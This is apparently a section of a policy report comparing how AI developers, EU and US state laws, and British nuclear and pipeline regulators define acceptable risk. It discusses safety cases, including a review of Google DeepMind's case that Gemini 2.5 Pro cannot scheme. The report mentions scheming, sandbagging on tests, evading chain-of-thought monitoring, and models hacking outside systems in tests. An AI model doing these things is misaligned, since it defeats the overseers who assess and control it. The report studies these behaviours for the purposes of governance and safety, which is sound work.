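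Outside reviewers can have conflicts of interest too. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, so Accenture has a large business interest in keeping the relationship. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before making it one of the assessors.

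Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't, because METR lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside. Anthropic's rules for external reviewers cover some relationships of this kind, but don't mention friendships or past relationships.

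METR's record counts against the strongest version of this criticism. METR publicly challenged Anthropic's "very low" rating, and NPR reports that its November assessment raised concerns about how close companies were to automating AI research. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, which the company could withdraw when it most wanted to avoid an unfavorable report. Companies have promised the White House that they will use outside auditors or evaluators, which could make it harder to withdraw the invitation.

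Anthropic could reduce the conflict of interest without giving an outside group a veto. Its board and the Trust must already approve Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk, and it could extend this requirement to every report. The delay would be small, because the reports come out only a few times a year. But the trustees would still depend on the staff who wrote the report unless the external review was also finished before they voted.

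## Do laws require companies to define acceptable risk?

In the European Union, companies that follow the official code of practice must define acceptable risk in advance and hold back any model that doesn't meet their definition. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York will do the same from January 2027. None of these rules sets a maximum level of risk, so each company chooses its own.

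### What the EU Code requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most advanced general-purpose models, which are large-scale dangers that come with those models' capabilities. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply.

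A company that signs the chapter has to write a framework that describes and justifies its acceptance criteria. For each risk, the company defines a series of tiers, which must meet three conditions:

- They describe what a model can do, though they may also include its propensities or an estimate of the risk.
- They are measurable.
- They include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached.

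The company must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and justify why this method works. It must use tiers for the risks of CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. For other systemic risks, it can choose a different kind of criterion if tiers aren't suitable.

The Code requires tiers to be "measurable", which makes it stricter than many voluntary frameworks, but the tiers mostly describe capability. For example, a company could set a tier at the point where half of a group of novices complete a laboratory procedure with the model's help. The Code then requires only that the company's safeguards be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The company must also estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but it may do so in words, such as "moderate".

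The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for a model becoming more capable after the assessment, tests missing some of the model's abilities, and people getting around or switching off safeguards. Suppose a company sets a tier at a test score of 50 percent, and its past tests have underestimated models by up to 15 points. A model that scores 40 percent might be at 55, so the company should treat it as having reached the tier. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't specify its size.

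### When a risk isn't acceptable

A signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. If it hasn't, or can foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again before proceeding. If necessary, it must also keep the model off the market, restrict it or withdraw it.

Most company frameworks lack a rule for ending a pause, but under the Code a company can resume once a new assessment finds the risks acceptable. How demanding this rule is depends on the company's criteria for acceptable risk.

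The rule may conflict with Anthropic's current policy, which no longer promises to hold back an inadequately protected model regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic has signed the Code, which bars it from proceeding with a model whose risks it considers unacceptable, and the Code's acceptance rules make no exception for competition. But they don't forbid a company from considering competition when it defines "acceptable", so Anthropic might be able to satisfy both documents that way.

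The Code does allow a comparison with other models for security. A company is exempt from the security requirements for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

Before releasing a model, the company normally gives a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. For example, a company might write that its justification would no longer hold if someone found a jailbreak that works on most biology questions. If that happened, the company would have to update the report and reassess the risks.

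The company has to say in advance what would undermine its decision, which comes close to a criterion for keeping a model available, but the company writes those conditions itself. The AI Office gets the full report, except for any redactions that national security laws require, while the public may see only a summary.

The Code can also be stricter than Anthropic's policy when a company weakens a safeguard. If a deliberate change to a model materially undermines the justification, the Code requires the company to finish a new assessment before releasing the change. Under its own policy, Anthropic can usually wait until its next Risk Report to explain a weaker safeguard. The Code's rule may not cover a filter that runs alongside a model, since removing the filter doesn't change the model itself.

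### Who sets the level in Europe?

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. CSET says it is critical that they decide this in advance, because doing so keeps them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release.

The protection is incomplete because a company can still update its framework. The company must include a changelog explaining how and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. A requirement to explain wouldn't have prevented Anthropic from narrowing its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, since Anthropic gave its reasons in a changelog.

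The Code is voluntary. The European Commission (2025) says companies can rely on the safety chapter to comply with the AI Act, but the chapter says that following it isn't "conclusive evidence" of compliance. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

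Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers could give the AI Office a say in what counts as acceptable risk, because a company has to justify its criteria and the office could find the justification inadequate. But the office has no official limit to compare the criteria with, and it needs staff who can challenge the company's experts. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

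Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies' models broke into outside systems during tests. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission would find it harder to stop a company from developing a model with unacceptable risks than from selling one.

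### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. The main duties in both laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

The California text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires such a developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The final New York text, published by the New York State Senate, uses the same words. The two laws list almost identical topics for the framework to cover, but California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" them, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them.

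| Subject | EU Code | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Thresholds** | Tiers that "are measurable" | "Defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" |
| **Whether safeguards suffice** | "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" | Reviewing the "adequacy of mitigations" |
| **Decision to proceed** | Only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable" | The review is "part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively internally |
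| **Who sets the acceptable level** | The company, which must justify its criteria to the AI Office | The company |
| **Maximum fine** | 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, for violating the AI Act | $1 million per violation in California. In New York, $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one |

Neither state law sets a limit on risk. A developer has to describe how it reviews its safeguards, but the laws don't define "adequacy" or forbid the release of a model whose safeguards turn out to be inadequate. However, a developer violates state law if it releases a model when its own framework forbids the release.

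If xAI had retained its limit of answering 1 in 20 restricted questions and then released a model that answered 1 in 10, California could have sought a fine, unless xAI successfully relied on its exception for releases with large benefits. It would be much harder to prove that xAI had violated its current promise to make "an overall judgment". The laws penalize companies for breaking a promise but not for making a vague one, so a company that wants to avoid fines has a reason to be vague.

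Both laws set numerical thresholds for severity. They define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model providing expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but neither law specifies how likely the harm has to be.

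They are more precise about the baseline for comparison. A developer can leave out the risk from information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only if that information comes "from a source other than a foundation model". It can therefore leave out the risk from information in a textbook, but not from information that people can get only from a rival's chatbot. This rules out one version of the marginal risk argument when a developer decides which risks its framework has to cover, but it doesn't prevent the developer from considering rivals when it decides whether its safeguards are adequate.

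### The limits that lawmakers dropped

Lawmakers in both states had previously tried to limit the risk itself. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The first version of the RAISE Act had a similar ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and on March 27, 2026, she signed a replacement without the ban. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the replacement as close to California's law in many respects.

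A ban on unreasonable risk wouldn't have set a numerical limit either, but a court could have decided that a company's own standard was too low, for example by comparing it with what other careful developers do. The disadvantage is that a company might not have learned what counted as unreasonable until after it released a model.

New York could still go further than California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules. The Act lets the office write rules to implement its provisions and consider additional reporting requirements, but doesn't explicitly let it set a limit on risk.

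A bill published by the New York State Senate (2026) in May would change this by requiring the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 to "prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would then have to decide which levels are unreasonable.

The final RAISE Act also omits third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Under another New York State Senate bill, outside verifiers would check whether a developer had complied with its framework. This would make it harder for developers to break their promises unnoticed, but a verifier could still approve a developer that had promised very little.

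Supporters of the current laws can argue that regulators don't yet know enough to set a limit. Brookings, a research organization, says California's approach starts with transparency and builds the evidence for later regulation. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the resulting system "foundational but limited" and questions whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk. Disclosure will provide better evidence if companies publish criteria that outsiders can compare with results, but neither law requires them to.

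### Did the laws produce sharper criteria?

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a second framework to meet their legal duties and kept the voluntary one. The legal frameworks cover more dangers, but they don't define acceptable risk any more precisely.

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code. Like the state laws, it covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI has to consider much smaller disasters than it does under the Preparedness Framework.

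The document has three tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. A model reaches the second tier for loss of control if, among other things, it can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought. The Preparedness Framework has no such threshold. But OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory and doesn't specify how often a model has to evade detection.

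OpenAI also promises to apply "appropriate safety margins", for example by treating a model as having crossed a capability threshold when OpenAI can't rule this out. This makes OpenAI more cautious about when safeguards are required, but doesn't define how much residual risk is acceptable. As the Code requires, OpenAI documents the conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold.

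OpenAI's public summary of its framework for the EU seems to fall short of the Code in two places. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which the Code requires, though the full version might include them. It also has only three cyber tiers, and the highest closely matches the Critical level that GPT-6 Astra reached in September, after OpenAI published the summary in May. Since the Code requires at least one tier that a model hasn't reached, OpenAI would need a fourth tier for Astra.

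Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, sabotage and loss of control, with tiers for assessing a model's capabilities. Williams and Freund point out that two months later, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The law therefore kept some subjects in a public framework after Anthropic had dropped them from the voluntary policy. But Anthropic's announcement does not describe a limit on how much risk may remain.

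Anthropic welcomed SB 53 partly because it would prevent safety commitments from being "abandoned quietly". The law wasn't designed to stop a company from dropping a commitment openly, as Anthropic did in February with its commitment to pause. That commitment was in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which is separate from the compliance framework it uses to meet its duties under SB 53. California can fine Anthropic for violating the compliance framework, but that penalty doesn't extend to promises that appear only in the voluntary policy. Both state laws do ban materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

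Other companies' frameworks now use language similar to the Code's. Google makes a "risk acceptance determination", and the Code has a "systemic risk acceptance determination". xAI's June 2026 framework includes a safety margin, as the Code requires, but no longer has numerical limits. The Code may have encouraged companies to treat accepting risk as a separate decision, but it hasn't led them to publish a maximum level of risk.

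### The White House Accord

The US government has no comparable law on acceptable risk, but it has negotiated voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.

On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

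None of these steps defines acceptable risk. The control standards might eventually require particular safeguards, but internal controls often concern procedure, such as who approves a release and what records the company keeps. The auditors are due to be in place a month before the standards. Until there is a shared standard for how much risk is acceptable, an auditor could confirm that a company followed its own process for accepting a risk without judging whether the risk was low enough.

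## How does a safety case justify the risk that remains?

The operator of a British nuclear plant has to convince a regulator, with a written argument and evidence, that the remaining risk is low enough. Engineers call this argument a safety case. AI companies have borrowed parts of the practice. Google requires a safety case before it releases a model that has reached one of its Critical Capability Levels, and Anthropic's "strong argument" would have to serve much the same purpose. Older industries also have published limits on risk, a rule for when an operator may stop adding safeguards, and regulators who can reject the argument.

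### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case starts with a top claim. For a gas pipeline, the claim might be that the operator can run one stretch of pipe past a particular suburb, at a stated pressure, for the next ten years without exposing residents to an unacceptable risk. The claim has to specify the use and the setting, because a pipe that is safe under farmland might not be safe under a housing estate.

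The operator then divides the top claim into subclaims and supports each one with evidence. British law sets a minimum for what operators must show if their pipeline could cause a major accident. According to UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from the UK's pipeline operators' association, an operator must show that it has identified every hazard that could cause such an accident and evaluated the risks. It must also show that it has an adequate safety management system and arrangements for audits.

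True subclaims can still fail to establish the top claim. If an inspection finds no corrosion in the steel, that is good evidence that corrosion won't make the pipe leak, but a builder could still hit the pipe with a digger. A doubt like this, which could overturn the conclusion, is called a defeater. The operator can answer it with evidence, for example by showing that patrols reliably spot building work in time. The operator can also change the design, or record the doubt as part of the remaining risk and explain why that risk is acceptable.

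The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a safety case to contain several independent lines of argument, so that the conclusion doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) adds that if a plant departs from established good practice, the operator must say so in the safety case and justify the departure.

### Three regions of risk

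British operators must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The court held that an employer may reject a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it would take is in "gross disproportion" to the risk, and that the employer must prove this.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, explains in *ALARP "at a glance"* that reducing a risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) may require the operator to spend more on safety than the benefit is worth, which an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits would not.

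HSE combines this test with limits on any one person's yearly risk of death. The limits come from its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, first published in 2001.

| Region | Yearly risk of death | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Unacceptable** | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The operator must reduce the risk or stop, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
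| **Tolerable** | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The operator must keep the risk ALARP and review it periodically |
| **Broadly acceptable** | Below 1 in a million | The regulator usually asks for nothing more, but the operator must still take any reasonably practicable measure |

HSE has a separate limit for disasters at major industrial sites. It considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if the estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The limit is based on the risk from a group of industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed this risk, and ministers decided that, after improvements, it was just tolerable.

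HSE uses both limits and a cost test because each has a weakness on its own. Fixed limits can lead to decisions based on unrealistic worst cases. If HSE only compared costs and benefits, a large enough benefit could justify any risk. HSE also considers a third rule, requiring the best available technology everywhere, but this might force a furniture maker to keep its factory as clean as a medicine factory.

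British regulators also distinguish between "tolerable" and "acceptable" risks. ONR explains that people tolerate a risk for the sake of some benefit, and expect the operator to keep reviewing it and to reduce it further when possible. They are prepared to leave an acceptable risk as it is. By these definitions, many of the risks that AI companies call acceptable would be tolerable at best, and the companies would still have to look for ways to reduce them.

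HSE calls the upper limits guidelines and says that they "rarely bite". For example, the death rate in agriculture, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) was about 1 in 13,000 per year in 1999/2000, far below the limit for workers. Most operators are in the tolerable region, where the decision depends on the gross disproportion test.

### Working the test on a pipeline

UKOPA illustrates the test with invented figures for a gas pipeline under a suburb. The operator expects 4.41 casualties per 10,000 years. Laying protective slabs over 100 meters of the pipe would reduce this to 0.77, preventing 3.64 casualties per 10,000 years.

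The slabs cost £125,000 and last 40 years, or £3,125 per year. They prevent 0.000364 casualties per year, so each casualty prevented costs about £8.6 million. UKOPA values preventing a death at £2.5 million, a figure originally used to appraise road schemes. The cost is therefore 3.4 times the benefit.

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the slabs. But UKOPA recommends treating a cost as grossly disproportionate only when it is about ten times the benefit. The slabs cost less than that, so the operator hasn't reduced the risk far enough without them.

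In UKOPA's second example, a rural pipeline would need 300 meters of slabs, and the ratio is 10.1. UKOPA considers this borderline and tells the operator to check that its assumptions are cautious before rejecting the slabs. The ratio for replacing the pipe with a thicker one is 24.9, which UKOPA considers clearly too high. If the operator can justify rejecting both measures, the remaining risk is ALARP.

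The factor of ten is a convention. HSE has no formula for deciding when a disproportion is gross, but its guidance offers rough factors of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. The factor increases with the risk because an operator should be willing to sacrifice more when people are in more danger.

Rules also limit what an operator may count as a cost. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, excludes costs to other people and unnecessarily expensive versions of a measure. It also treats delayed income differently from lost income. An oil company that stops production to make a platform safer can still sell the oil later, so it may count the lost interest and some extra operating costs, but not the full value of the oil.

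An AI company that delays a launch by six weeks could make a stronger case for counting lost revenue, because its customers might move to a rival in the meantime. But it could count only the revenue it showed it would lose permanently, not all six weeks of sales.

The draft also warns that an analysis can be wrong by a factor of three or more. If so, a ratio that exceeds the threshold by less than that factor isn't convincing unless the operator has already used cautious figures. Even the thicker pipe's ratio, 24.9, is only about two and a half times UKOPA's threshold of ten, so an operator with very uncertain data might have trouble justifying a decision that looks easy in the example.

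### Aviation's one-in-a-billion target

Aviation regulators limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this limit comes from an overall objective of less than one accident caused by an aircraft's systems per 10 million hours. If about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident on a large aircraft, each can have only a hundredth of that risk, which is one in a billion.

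No manufacturer can verify this through flight tests, because one aircraft would take more than 100,000 years to complete a billion flight hours. Engineers instead calculate the figure from the failure rates of smaller parts, which they can measure. Suppose an aircraft has two independent control systems, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any hour. The chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, which meets the target.

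This works only if the two systems are independent. If both depend on the same power supply, one fault can disable them together, and the engineers can't simply multiply the two probabilities. FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, therefore covers the justification of assumptions and data sources as well as the calculation. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) standardized the criteria for these assessments, partly in response to accidents and incidents.

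Independence is harder to establish for AI safeguards. If a model's refusals and a separate classifier each miss 1 in 1,000 attacks, only 1 in a million would get past both if their failures were independent. But an attacker can keep revising a jailbreak until it defeats both at once, whereas a valve fault isn't designed to exploit a weakness in the backup system.

### What outsiders can check

In these industries, the operator doesn't choose its own limit. HSE's published figures for nuclear risk go back to Sir Frank Layfield's public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. HSE quotes his 1986 report as saying that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond to them.

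Outsiders can also check many of the claims against experience. HSE can count how many construction workers die each year, and an airline can record how often a part fails. A company that claims a much lower failure rate than everyone else has to explain why.

The regulator, ONR, can also act on its own judgment by refusing permission for an activity, ordering a plant to stop operating or bringing a prosecution (in Scotland, it recommends one). If a plant's risks are above the upper limits, ONR considers shutting it down.

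The operator also has to reopen the case after the regulator accepts it. Nuclear sites carry out periodic safety reviews, which look at least ten years ahead and compare the plant with modern standards as well as those in force when it was built. If a cheaper or better safeguard has become available since the last review, the operator has to consider adding it.

Most of ONR's numerical targets are policy rather than law, and it can still let a plant continue above them if the operator has no practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term and has a clear plan to do so later. A store full of radioactive waste, for example, can't be switched off. British safety cases therefore depend on judgment too, but the final judgment is made by the regulator rather than the operator.

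### A safety case for misuse safeguards

An AI company could make a similar argument about misuse. Suppose its top claim is that releasing a model through its own app for the next six months will keep the added chance of a biological attack at or below 1 in 10,000 per year. With invented numbers, its subclaims might be these:

- About 20 people a year would try to use the model for such an attack.
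- The safeguards would stop 95 percent of them, so about one person a year would get through.
- Each person who gets through has a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out an attack that would otherwise have failed.

Multiplying these figures gives a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, which just meets the claim. Evidence for the first subclaim might come from intelligence agencies, for the second from expert testers who try to get past the safeguards, and for the third from laboratory experiments with novices.

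The most important defeater would be a jailbreak posted online. If all 20 people could use it, the risk would rise to 1 in 500 per year, even though the model hadn't changed. The company would need evidence that it could find and block a public jailbreak quickly. It should also say in advance that it will reopen the case if it can't.

OpenAI's public summary of its Safeguards Report for GPT-6 Astra has some of these parts but doesn't estimate the remaining risk, so a reader can't tell how much any one weakness changes the conclusion.

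### Google DeepMind's scheming case

Google DeepMind argued in a 2025 safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. The company didn't have to prove that the model had good intentions, because a model that can't scheme successfully can't cause this kind of harm, whatever its goals are.

DeepMind claimed that a model would need both great skill at acting undetected and a basic understanding of its own situation. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have both.

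Barrett and colleagues reviewed this case from outside the company in 2026. Six people each worked on it about one day a week for three months, or roughly four months of full-time work in total. DeepMind clarified the top claim at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby that is meant to produce "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. Bloomfield was also one of the reviewers. They first read the case separately, to avoid influencing one another, and noted their concerns. They then checked its scope and logic, worked out for themselves how severe harm could occur, and judged how strongly the evidence supported each claim. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against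 important parts of the original.

The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and publishing its tests. But they found that the top claim left out much of what a safety case normally specifies:

- **The harm.** DeepMind didn't define "severe". The reviewers had to use their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident.
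- **The system.** It wasn't clear whether the case covered only the model or also its tools, long-term memory and safeguards.
- **The setting.** The case applied to "internal deployment", but this could mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Gmail.
- **The duration.** The case didn't say which observed behavior would make it invalid.

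The last omission matters more for AI than for a pipeline. Understanding its situation makes a model more useful, and so do some of the abilities that would help it act undetected. Google therefore has a commercial reason to build these abilities, even though the model is safe because it lacks them.

The reviewers also challenged DeepMind's first step by looking for severe harm that didn't require stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a software error sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases, a change to a powerful system got past ordinary checks and caused the damage without a saboteur.

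CrowdStrike is the better counterexample, since Knight Capital's losses were below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Although both incidents were accidents and DeepMind's safety case was about scheming, a scheming model with the same access could make the same change on purpose. It would have to escape notice only until the change took effect.

The tests supported a narrower conclusion than DeepMind had drawn. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't reliably show the relevant abilities on these tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in actual use. DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. It had also listed its own doubts without estimating how much risk they left or explaining why that risk was acceptable.

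After the review, a reader can still use the safety case as evidence of how the model performed on the tests, but not as a general justification for using the model anywhere inside Google. The reviewers weren't sure DeepMind had intended it as one, and they couldn't tell whether Google had used the case in a decision about Gemini 2.5 or had published it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which would be harsh for a research paper but is right if Google wants to rely on arguments like this one.

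### Confirmation bias and missing data

Critics worry that safety cases invite confirmation bias. A company that wants to release a model will look for evidence that the model is safe, and a neat structure of claims and subclaims can make a weak argument look rigorous. The company may also stop looking for problems once it has filled in every part of the structure.

Barrett and colleagues propose having outsiders try to show that a system isn't safe to deploy. They reviewed DeepMind's case this way, which is how they found the CrowdStrike example. This kind of review takes time, and AI companies release models quickly. In October 2026, Google gave cyber defenders access to two new Gemini models within about a month, while the review of one argument about one model had taken three months. But eight people working full-time could do four person-months of work in about two weeks, so a company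 could fit a similar review into a launch schedule if it gave the reviewers access early enough.

A determined reviewer will nearly always find some doubt, so someone still has to decide which doubts should stop a release. ONR can make that decision in the nuclear industry, but DeepMind's reviewers could only publish their concerns.

Even a sound argument can fail if the company doesn't do what the argument describes. The reviewers point out that the aviation, nuclear power and medical device industries always require evidence about the organization and its processes in addition to product tests. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, were off for its contractors. An audit of where the classifiers were running might have revealed this, but more tests of the classifiers wouldn't have.

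A second objection is that AI lacks the failure data that make older safety cases credible. No one has a record of AI-assisted biological attacks from which to calculate a rate, and models change too quickly for old results to stay useful. Ziosi and colleagues also note that this pace has prevented a stable scientific consensus.

Nuclear regulators have a milder version of this problem, because severe accidents are too rare to provide much data. ONR expects operators to use cautious assumptions and to check for "cliff-edge" effects, where a small change in an assumption makes the consequences far worse. The public jailbreak in the earlier example is one such effect. HSE also asks for stricter measures as uncertainty increases, and doesn't treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

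The comparison has limits. Engineers can test a pump thousands of times and rely on the results, but an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test. Engineers can also choose cautious assumptions more easily because they understand the physics. An AI company can partly make up for these differences by collecting its own data, such as how long expert attackers take to break each safeguard, but these data won't give it an accident rate.

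The nuclear industry doesn't calculate a rate for deliberate attacks either. ONR doesn't use its risk framework for security because an "intelligent adversary" plans ahead in ways that numerical estimates can't capture. Instead, ONR considers the government's current threat assessment, how attractive and vulnerable the target is, and how much damage an attack could do. So an AI company that gives no probability for misuse isn't necessarily less rigorous than a nuclear plant.

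But a nuclear plant doesn't write the government's assessment of the threats, whereas Anthropic chose which attackers its own security standard covered.

### What the AI frameworks borrow and leave out

The table compares British practice with the frameworks of Anthropic (version 3.4), OpenAI (version 2) and Google (version 3.1).

| Part of the practice | British nuclear plants and pipelines | AI frameworks |
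|---|---|---|
| **Written argument** | The operator must demonstrate that it has controlled the risk of a major accident | Google requires safety cases for some models. OpenAI's Safeguards Reports and Anthropic's Risk Reports serve a similar purpose |
| **Upper limit on risk** | Published by the regulator, mostly as guidance | None |
| **When to stop adding safeguards** | When the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate | When the risk is "sufficiently minimized" (OpenAI) or "acceptable" (Google), or when the benefits justify it (Anthropic) |
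| **Doubts** | The operator must justify any departure from good practice | The companies disclose some weaknesses, but have no rule for which ones must be resolved before release |
| **Reopening the case** | Periodic reviews against modern standards | Anthropic reports every three to six months. OpenAI and Google reassess after certain changes |
| **Who can reject the argument** | The regulator | The company's own leaders, board or review bodies |

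Anthropic reviews its risks much more often than a nuclear plant operator does, which is appropriate because its models change several times a year. But a nuclear review also covers what more the operator could reasonably do to reduce risk. None of the three AI frameworks requires a company to list the safeguards it considered and rejected, with the cost of each.

Google's principle of proportionality is the closest to ALARP, but it lacks the presumption that the company will add a safeguard. Suppose a filter would cost £3 million a year and prevent £1 million in expected harm. Google could reject it because the cost exceeds the benefit. Under ALARP, the company would probably have to install it, since a cost three times the benefit isn't usually grossly disproportionate when the danger is large.

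British practice also has a clearer rule for dropping a safeguard. HSE accepts weaker controls if sound evidence shows that the hazard is significantly less dangerous than previously thought and the new arrangements still keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). An operator may also drop a measure that went beyond accepted good practice. Google can instead cite a low rate of attempted misuse, without showing that the hazard itself is smaller.

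The biggest difference is that AI companies can cite a competitor's behavior as a reason to proceed. ONR deals with a similar problem when delaying work at one nuclear site could increase the risk at another. It first judges whether the operator has reduced its own risk far enough, considering only what that operator controls. If the operator hasn't, ONR can weigh the effects elsewhere, including any the operator raises, when it decides what to do.

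Anthropic already assesses absolute risk separately from marginal risk, but no regulator then decides whether the behavior of Anthropic's rivals is a good enough reason to proceed.

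## Could the criteria be made more precise?

AI companies could make some of their criteria more precise now, especially the results that safeguards must achieve before a release. A limit on the risk itself would be harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk can differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Why companies prefer open wording

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, July 2026) explains, mostly in its changelog, why the criteria are not more precise. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped committing to particular tests because tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or be too cautious. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one. Anthropic later found lists of required safeguards "overly rigid".

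The recent history of cyber tests supports this. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., December 2025) used Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, to help estimate how much AI assists attackers. By July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) had ruled out Cybench for its own proposal because the best models solved about 93 percent of it. A company that had written a Cybench score into its framework would soon have needed a new test.

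A company can name a test and write a rule for replacing it. For example, it could promise to run the old and new tests on the same model, publish both results, and explain how the new passing score compares with the old one.

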